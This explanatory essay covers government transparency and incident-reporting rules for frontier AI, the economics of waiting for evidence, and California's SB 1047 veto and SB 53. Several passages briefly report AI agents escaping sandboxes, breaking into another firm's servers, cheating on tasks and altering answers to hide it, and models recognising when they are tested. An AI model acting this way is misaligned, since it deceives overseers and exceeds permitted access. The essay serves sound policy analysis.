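# Transparency and evidence-gathering rules as government responses to disagreement among AI experts

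## What governments can ask for when AI experts disagree

Transparency and evidence-gathering rules require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to tell governments or the public what they know about the risks of those models. A company may have to publish its safety plans, report accidents or let outsiders test a model, but it still decides what to build and when to release it. California passed such a law, SB 53, after a 2025 expert report proposed "trust but verify", an approach in which developers design their own safeguards and outsiders check their claims. China and the European Union have also begun to introduce measures that produce evidence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments set up this survey of research after a 2023 summit, and over 100 experts helped prepare it.

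These rules mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. An *information duty* is a legal duty to publish something, report it or open it to inspection. A *substantive limit* forbids, caps or sets conditions on an activity.

Many governments chose transparency and evidence-gathering rules while eminent AI scientists were publicly disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is. This disagreement may explain the choice, but other causes could have led to the same rules. Better information also may not settle the disagreement in time to matter, since models improve from month to month and major laws usually take years.

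### What the experts disagree about

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the technique behind today's AI. LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about several incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and thought such failures were entirely preventable. At an event in Seoul, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he dismissed AI takeover as science fiction. He argued that progress comes gradually and field by field,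 not in a sudden leap, and that today's AI only reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software. The software exception is a large one, because agents need software skill to break into servers.

Bengio draws the opposite lesson from the same incidents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it, and he called the threat unprecedented. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had already placed these events in a longer history of misalignment, the researchers' term for AI behaviour that nobody intended. He thinks the danger is present now, and in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) he asks for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Bengio and colleagues are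 more guarded in the survey he chairs, which uses evidence published before December 2025. They found that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the split to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

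### From a published document to a ban

A government facing this dispute can choose among measures that take more or less freedom away from a developer.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | Set out in public how it assesses and reduces severe risks (a *safety framework*), or what its tests found | Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |
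| Incident reports | Notify an authority when a model has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm | A company tells a regulator that its agent broke into another firm's servers |
| Testing access | Let a government body or outside evaluator examine a model, before or after release | The UK AI Security Institute measured how well two models performed steps needed to copy themselves |
| Audits | Let a reviewer check the model, or the company's conduct, against a standard | An auditor checks whether a company ran the tests that its safety framework promises |
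| If-then commitments | Put stated protections in place, or stop work, once a model shows a stated capability | A company restricts access to a model that can coach a novice in making a biological weapon |
| Substantive limits | Refrain from an activity, or meet a condition before starting it | A law forbids the release of a model that has failed a safety test |

The ranking is rough, since an intrusive audit can burden a developer more than a lax licence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws nearly the same line between information duties and limits. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, and *substantive* regulation governs what they may do with their systems. In the paper's comparison with food, a nutrition label is process regulation and a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation.

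If-then commitments fall between information duties and limits. The AI policy publication Transformer explains them with an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. In the example, a company finds that its model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. That finding is the *trigger*, the event that obliges the company to act. The company might then have to show that even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The commitment works as a limit only after the trigger. Until then, the company only has to write a plan and test its models regularly, which is much the same burden as an information duty.

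Supporters of the idea disagree about who should write the conditions. Some would rely on voluntary promises by companies, and others want governments to set the terms. Transformer prefers a law that requires companies to write their own commitments and keep them. It argues that competitive pressure erodes promises, that nobody yet knows enough to write the details into law, and that a legislature that starts work only after a dangerous capability appears could lose another two years.

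### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call it an *evidence dilemma* when governments have to decide while knowledge lags behind the technology. "By acting too early, policymakers risk implementing ineffective or even harmful interventions", they write, but "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". Which error is worse depends on what a government can expect to learn by waiting, and there is a body of theory on that question.

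Part of the dilemma comes from secrecy, which disclosure rules target directly. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but they never share much of this outside the company. Outsiders can't recreate it because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

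Developers also don't fully understand their own models. Researchers often cannot say why a model produced a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A law requiring the company to publish those scores would have produced accurate but misleading information. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Testing access and incident reports can slowly produce new evidence, which a duty to publish existing results cannot do even if a regulator enforces it strictly.

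### Two readings of "evidence-based" policy

Nobody in this debate is against evidence. The quarrel is over what a government should do while it is missing.

In 2024 seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University as first author, wrote that highly committal policy should rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. A year later Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors put more weight on how policy can produce evidence. They want governments to respond to expert disagreement by speeding up research where predictions diverge most, as they do over loss of control, AI-enabled attacks and large-scale job losses. They also want incentives for testing with trusted outsiders before release, more disclosure to the public and officials, and monitoring of harms after release. They call for legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service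 often forbid the deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards that rigorous testing requires. Throughout, they ask for attention to *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

Casper and colleagues replied to the 2024 essay before the fuller version appeared. They objected that a high bar of proof favours whatever is easy to measure, has happened before and suits the people holding the data. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it. They also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 essay's seventeen authors had company ties it did not disclose. This second point is a fair complaint about disclosure but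 doesn't rebut the essay's argument, and the 2025 version lists company roles and warns against the same tobacco precedent.

Casper and colleagues recommend 15 "evidence-seeking" goals for governments. The first two are government institutes that study AI risks and a register of frontier models. Most of the others would require developers to document what a model is for, their own and independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare one company's documents with those of its peers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. In February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States each had only the government institutes fully in place, and none of the seven jurisdictions in the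 comparison let courts compare documents.

Requiring companies to document dangers should provide information and also encourage companies to act on it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff may later show the memo to a jury. When the law requires the memo, a company has a strong reason to deal with the danger it has recorded.

Both programmes include outside testing, disclosure and reports of harm, but they disagree about substantive limits. Bommasani's group would hold these limits to a high standard of proof, whereas Casper and colleagues consider ignorance a legitimate reason to postpone a limit, but not always a sufficient one. The disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests, and Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

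### Why both camps can live with information duties

Transparency and evidence-gathering rules suit a divided field because each side can expect the results to support its view. Someone who shares LeCun's view will expect incident reports to show badly built sandboxes and careless management, while someone who shares Bengio's will expect them to show agents getting around controls that worked as designed. Neither side has to concede anything beforehand, and legislators who cannot judge between them don't have to choose. If-then commitments, which Transformer describes as "worldview-agnostic", have the same appeal because their protections take effect only if the dangerous capability appears.

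AI experts agree on more than their public disputes suggest. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Bengio on the steering committee. They found a high level of agreement on what to study and on the need for more reporting. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is close to LeCun's diagnosis, and conclude that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability.

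Experts who agree to collect evidence may still disagree about what it would mean, though. LeCun says the agents in the recent incidents did exactly what their operators had asked, while Bengio says they acted against instructions. The instructions and the agents' logs should do much to settle that disagreement, but they would not settle whether such behaviour foreshadows a loss of control over stronger systems. Bengio and colleagues admit that the evidence is still too limited to say how today's behaviour will carry over to those systems.

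### Other explanations for the same rules

Information duties suit a situation in which experts disagree, but the disagreement may not be why governments adopted them. Three other causes, alone or together, could explain the duties.

Companies may have accepted disclosure rules in order to defeat something stronger. Disclosure costs them less than a ban, and several had already promised much of what the rules require. They still have a reason to dislike it, because the information may persuade legislators to impose limits later. Companies also have ties to the researchers who produce the evidence. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Funding doesn't prove bias, and some company leaders stress the dangers of AI themselves. If industry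 resistance is the main reason governments require disclosure instead of setting limits, early drafts of a law should contain limits that are removed after lobbying, even though no new evidence has appeared.

Governments may ask for documents rather than license models because they lack technical staff. A licensing authority has to judge whether a model is safe, while an office that receives documents can open with far fewer specialists. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough expertise to engage with AI research at all. If this explanation is right, governments would leave most of the testing to developers, and governments with strong institutes would go further than the rest.

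A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments similarly fear losing ground to other countries. The stakes are highest for the United States, which produced about 64 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and for China, which produced about 24 percent. If this fear is the deciding factor, we would expect officials to defend weak rules by pointing to competitors, and to loosen them when competitors do, whatever scientists are saying at the time.

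Official statements alone will not show whether scientific doubt or one of these other causes shaped a government's policy, since anyone who opposes a limit for other reasons can cite disagreement among experts, as tobacco companies did for years. A government gives better evidence that the disagreement shaped its policy if it names the open scientific question, requires information that bears on it, and changes its rules once the question is answered.

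## When waiting for evidence pays

The evidence dilemma is a new name for an old problem in economics. The problem is hardest when a government cannot undo what it does while waiting to learn more. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s to study forests and later applied it to pollution and climate change. Two more recent models apply it to AI and lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

### The value of keeping options open

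Information has value for a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. A government that would allow a model's release whatever the tests showed gains nothing from testing. If some results would change its decision, the value of the information is the average gain from deciding after seeing the results rather than before.

An irreversible choice loses the benefit of waiting for evidence. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, brought this idea into the economics of conservation. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces the forest's uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

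The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. An owner who waits for one period learns whether it does. Keeping the forest is then worth 320 in total if the information is there and 60 if it is not, while clearing it after the wait is worth 140 either way. The owner therefore keeps the forest if it contains the information and clears it otherwise, which is worth 230 on average if both cases are equally likely. An owner who must decide before learning this can get an average of 190 by keeping the forest, or 140 by planning to clear it after the wait. The difference between 230 and 190, which is 40, is the forest's *quasi-option value*.

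Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the value of keeping the forest, C the value of clearing it, and E an average over what might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]).

The left-hand term is the average value of the best choice in each case, and the right-hand term is the value of the single choice that is best on average. The difference is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion. It does depend on learning, so if the owner will know no more next year than today, delay gains nothing.

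Option value is a reason for caution, but other benefits can outweigh it. Clearing the forest today brings in a crop one period earlier, and a large enough crop is worth more than the lost option. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher themselves treated irreversibility as something to weigh against the other costs and benefits. Information also costs money, and a government should buy it only when its expected value exceeds its price.

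### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

The effects of a rule can be as hard to undo as the damage it is meant to prevent. A power station that has installed filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A government therefore has a reason to wait before imposing the rule, but the risk of lasting damage is a reason to hurry. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case in which these two reasons nearly cancel out.

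In his example, a policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. By an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high is worth $87 million more. This result is sensitive to the assumption that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, acting now is better by $162 million.

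Greater uncertainty can favour waiting. When Pindyck widens the range of future damage to $0 or $40 a ton, with the same average, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. A government that waits would still act in the bad case, so making that case worse does not strengthen the argument for acting early. In the good case, a government that acted early has wasted its $2 billion, and the lower the damage, the less it gets for the money. A wide spread of expert opinion is therefore not, by itself, a reason for early limits.

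This depends on damage that rises in proportion to pollution. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, adds that damage may be barely noticeable up to some unknown threshold and near-catastrophic beyond it. That possibility favours earlier and stronger action, though he finds no formula for how much earlier or stronger. The AI harms that worry Bengio look more like this threshold case than the proportional one. A government can repeal a disclosure rule far more easily than it can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. But if a ban drives a research group abroad, that may be nearly as hard to reverse as the release of a model's weights.

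### Does expected progress in science justify caution?

Some people say that a government should hold off on regulating AI because it will soon know more from research, and others say that it should restrain the technology until it does. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when each side is right.

They imagine a society that consumes a possibly toxic product over two periods. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption, and between the periods scientists learn more about how toxic the product is. The prospect of that research affects consumption today in two opposing ways. Society can expect to manage the danger better later, so it has less reason to limit consumption now. But its later exposure will also vary more, because it will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, and a prudent society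 prepares for that variability by consuming less today.

The need for caution is the stronger consideration only if *prudence* is more than twice as strong as *risk aversion*. If v(x) is the satisfaction people get from consuming x, risk aversion is −v″/v′, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how much people save against an uncertain future. For a standard family of functions with a single parameter γ, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so this condition doesn't settle much in practice.

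In their simulations with γ at 0.5, the prospect of informative research cuts consumption today from 10 to 4. If society also cannot clean up the toxin faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2, the same prospect raises consumption today if the damage is reversible and can raise or lower it if the damage is irreversible. Scientific progress is therefore an equally weak argument for and against limits now. Irreversible harm is a firmer basis for caution, since in this model it always favors lower consumption today.

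### Two economic models of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds growth but may prove disastrous. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch, but if disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. A sector should switch once its extra output is worth more than its expected loss, which depends on the chance that disaster strikes soon, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage.

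The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will come. If μ is the probability society assigns to a disaster ever coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. They set λ at 5 percent a year. After twenty years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after forty, to about 3 percent.

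Adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back and damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about 40 years for a technology that improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years for one that improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. Remedies include taxes that differ by sector and a *regulatory sandbox*, which here restricts use of the technology by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

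In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches a very different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so society learns nothing if nobody uses it.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, that a harmful AI does damage of 40 per period, and that the chance of harm is 30 percent. Use then loses 2 per period on average (10 minus 30 percent of 40), so a government that could never learn whether AI is harmful would forbid it. But suppose full use in the first period reveals whether it is. If AI is harmful, the government withdraws it. If it is safe, which has a 70 percent chance, society gains another 10 in the second period. The average gain of 7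 in the second period outweighs the expected loss of 2 in the first, for a total of 5. A pessimist should therefore want fast adoption in this example, as long as the government can withdraw the technology.

Gans calls his own assumption *learning by doing* and Acemoglu and Lensman's *lab learning*. He compares how the prospect of learning changes the best first-period adoption rate under each assumption. An optimist here is someone who, given what is known today, expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage.

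| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the lab, whether or not anyone uses AI | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

The two models differ on whether society can learn about the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume it can for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Environmental economists debated the same question in the 1980s. Critics of Fisher and Hanemann noted that development sometimes produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that an oil company learns whether there is oil off California by drilling, but replied that biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down.

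AI has dangers of both kinds. A laboratory can check whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen before the public gets access. It can't measure in advance how a chatbot will change the way pupils study over several years, which is close to one of Gans's examples. Loss of control is harder to classify because models can now often recognise a test. Gans's argument for speed is weakest for the gravest harms because it requires that society can survive the harm, learn from it and then reverse course. He writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

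The models also disagree less than their headline results suggest, because learning from use does not always require much use. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to get the answer. If one exploratory well is enough, there is no need to build the whole oilfield. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest that later work could study trials in a few sectors. For AI, this would mean a limited release with close monitoring, rather than a long wait or a rush.

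In both models, the absence of observed harm is evidence that AI is safe, but only if harm would become known. Under Gans's formula, a government that starts with a 20 percent estimate of the chance of harm and sees none while half the economy uses AI should lower its estimate to 11 percent. If companies report only half of the harms that appear, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. A government that wrongly assumes the reports are complete will be too confident that AI is safe, which is a good reason to make incident reporting enforceable even under Gans's assumptions.

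### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of causing harm that would cost $100 billion. A limit on the technology would cost $8 billion and prevent the harm completely.

With no further evidence, the government loses 10 on average by doing nothing (10 percent of 100) and 8 by imposing the limit, so it should impose the limit. It could also test first. The test catches 80 percent of harmful technologies and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of harmless ones. An alarm raises the chance of harm from 10 to about 31 percent, because out of every 100 technologies, 8 harmful ones and 18 harmless ones set it off. Limiting is then clearly worthwhile. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of harm falls to about 3 percent, and the government should leave the technology alone.

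Waiting is risky because the harm may come before the result. Let q be the chance of this if the technology is harmful. Once the harm has happened, a limit is pointless, so the government does not impose one or incur its cost.

| What happens if the government tests first | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, and the harm comes before the result | 0.10 × q | 100 | 10q |
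| Harmful, and the test catches it in time | 0.10 × (1 − q) × 0.80 | 8 | 0.64 − 0.64q |
| Harmful, and the test misses it | 0.10 × (1 − q) × 0.20 | 100 | 2 − 2q |
| Harmless, with a false alarm | 0.90 × 0.20 | 8 | 1.44 |
| Harmless, with a clear result | 0.90 × 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.08 + 7.36q. If the harm can never come early, testing first leads to a loss of 4.08, which is 3.92 less than limiting at once. Testing first is better until 4.08 + 7.36q reaches 8, which happens at q = 3.92/7.36, or about 53 percent.

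Suppose the government acts on only half of the alarms, chosen without regard to whether they are false, rather than on all of them as assumed so far. Of the technologies that reach the test, it now stops 40 percent of the harmful ones in time and limits 10 percent of the harmless ones. Its average cost is 10q + 0.10 × (1 − q) × (0.40 × 8 + 0.60 × 100) + 0.90 × 0.10 × 8, or 7.04 + 3.68q. The break-even value of q is 0.96/3.68, or about 26 percent, which is half of what it was when the government acted on every alarm. If the government acts on fewer than about a third of alarms, it should limit at once even if the harm can never come early.

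The government could also impose a temporary limit during the test. If this costs 2 and blocks all early harm, the total cost is 2 + 4.08 = 6.08 regardless of q, which is less than the 8 for a permanent limit. It is also less than the cost of unprotected waiting when 7.36q is greater than 2, or when q is above about 27 percent. But the government still has to act on the result. If it ignores half of the alarms, the total rises to 2 + 7.04 = 9.04, which is more than the cost of a permanent limit from the start.

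The example simplifies in several ways that make waiting look better. It treats the 10 percent as agreed, though the experts dispute that number. It makes the test free and holds the harm at 100 during the wait, although Acemoglu and Lensman expect damage to grow with capability. It also assumes that a late limit costs no more than an early one, although companies and customers may by then depend on the technology. Two other simplifications make the limit look better. The example assumes that the limit works perfectly, which few real limits do, and it ignores the risk that a government never lifts a bad rule.

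### Five questions for the cases

The arithmetic suggests what to ask of any rule that produces evidence in place of a limit.

1. *Can the evidence separate the camps?* In the example, a limit is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 8 percent. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent moves only to about 4 percent after an alarm, and still opposes the limit. Someone who starts at 50 percent falls only to 20 percent after a clear result, and still wants it. Neither changes sides, whatever the test finds. A test that caught 95 percent of harmful cases with 5 percent false alarms could change both minds, taking the sceptic to 16 percent after an alarm and the other to 5 percent after a clear result. Whether real findings have this power is an open matter, which forecasters from the two camps have tried to settle by asking what would change their minds.

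2. *Is the evidence independent of the regulated firm?* A company that hides half of its alarms has the same effect on the sums as a government that ignores half, and cuts the break-even point from 53 to 26 percent. The government also cannot see that this has happened.

3. *Does the evidence arrive before the harm?* This is q. A rule can produce excellent evidence and still be a bad bargain if models become dangerous faster than officials can collect and read the reports.

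4. *Does a date or trigger bind someone to decide?* The whole gain from testing comes from decisions that the results change. A deadline, or a finding that obliges a named official to act, makes it more likely that an alarm leads to a decision.

5. *What happens if nobody decides?* If the government tests without protection and then ignores every alarm, the cost goes back to 10, as if nobody had run the test. If a temporary limit stays in force until someone lifts it, inaction leaves people protected, but they may go on paying for a limit on a harmless technology.

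## California's disclosure law and the veto that led to it

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have set substantive limits on frontier models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies on information duties instead. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Between the veto and the signing, a group of experts wrote a report for the governor, a committee of the state Assembly published an explanation of its amendments, and trade groups sent letters asking for changes. These documents show how expert disagreement led to information duties, and which parts of the result it does not explain.

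### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to prevent it. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

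An outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

Much of SB 1047 was closer to a duty to provide information than the dispute over it suggested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have made companies write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. That fairly describes most of the bill, but not the release ban, which would have let the state challenge in court a company's judgement that its model was safe enough.

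### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the danger was real and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His objections were mostly about which models the bill covered. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also disliked applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. Nor would he settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported his announcement that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and others would help to develop such an analysis.

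Scientists were divided over the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, then LeCun, among the bill's critics. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists Nobel laureates among its supporters. But Newsom did not mention any disagreement about how likely a catastrophe was. He demanded evidence without saying what finding would have persuaded him to sign, so he gave Wiener no test that a later bill could meet.

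### The expert report

Li led the governor's working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a long review by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published in June 2025. Bommasani had also led the essays on evidence-based policy, and Bengio was one of the draft's reviewers.

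"Experts disagree on the probability of these risks", Bommasani and colleagues write in the report, referring to severe and possibly irreversible harms. There is already clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations, but the evidence is unclear, though growing, for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. Experts read this unclear evidence very differently. Some think these harms are decades away, and others think society-wide harm could come within months. Because the evidence is inconclusive, Bommasani and colleagues consider policies that would generate more, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harm after release. Together with whistleblower protections, these make up the "trust but verify" approach.

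The link between scientific disagreement and information duties is explicit but limited. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill and did not argue that disagreement rules out limits. They also rejected the idea that policy must wait for observed harm, arguing that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. California's next bill was still less strict than SB 1047, so the strength of the evidence alone did not determine how strict the bill was.

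### SB 53 as Newsom signed it

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after the expert report came out. The Assembly committee introduced them by quoting the first *International AI Safety Report* on the evidence dilemma, along with Newsom's veto message. It wrote that Newsom had stressed the importance of addressing this dilemma, but it was reading the scientists' argument into his veto. He never used the term, and the veto had mostly been about something else.

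The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any *frontier developer*, defined as anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil fines.

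The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities would be dangerous, how it reduces the risks, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover how the company uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, responds to incidents, and addresses the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's controls. The company must follow its framework and review it every year.

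Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

A catastrophic risk, in this law, is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The law then defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

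- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

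Only the last kind can give the state warning before anyone is hurt. If an agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, its developer would have to report the break-in only if the harm was catastrophic or the agent had also deceived the developer in this way. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to inform a dispute about loss of control, because the two camps disagree about how to interpret near misses.

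Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

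The law protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

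From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed. The Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Neither report requires anyone to make a decision. The emergency office must review each incident report but has no power under the law to stop a model, so unless the legislature acts on what it learns, companies will keep disclosing information and releasing models.

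### What changed between July and September 2025

The Assembly committee first strengthened the bill. On 16 July it added yearly independent audits, arguing that nobody would expect complete honesty from students grading their own exams. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also made three changes that survived: it lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 casualties to 50, and added the 24-hour notice and the annual summary.

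Amendments weakened SB 53 on 29 August and again by 5 September, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed most of these changes in a second *SB 53* analysis (2025) and said they were made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the bill as the committee amended it in July with the final law. The "business coalition" is a group of trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

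| Subject | July 2025 | Final law | Who asked for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Opponents, not named |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Developer must report it | No report | Not stated |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury, unless it fits another category | Business coalition, which wanted narrower definitions in general |
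| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | Business coalition, which wanted more confidentiality in general |
| Transparency report | Results, reasoning and limitations | Summaries, which can be part of an existing model card | Business coalition |
| Safety framework | "In specific detail" | A description of the company's approach | Business coalition |
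| Whistleblowers | Included contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees who handle these risks | Business coalition |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Business coalition |
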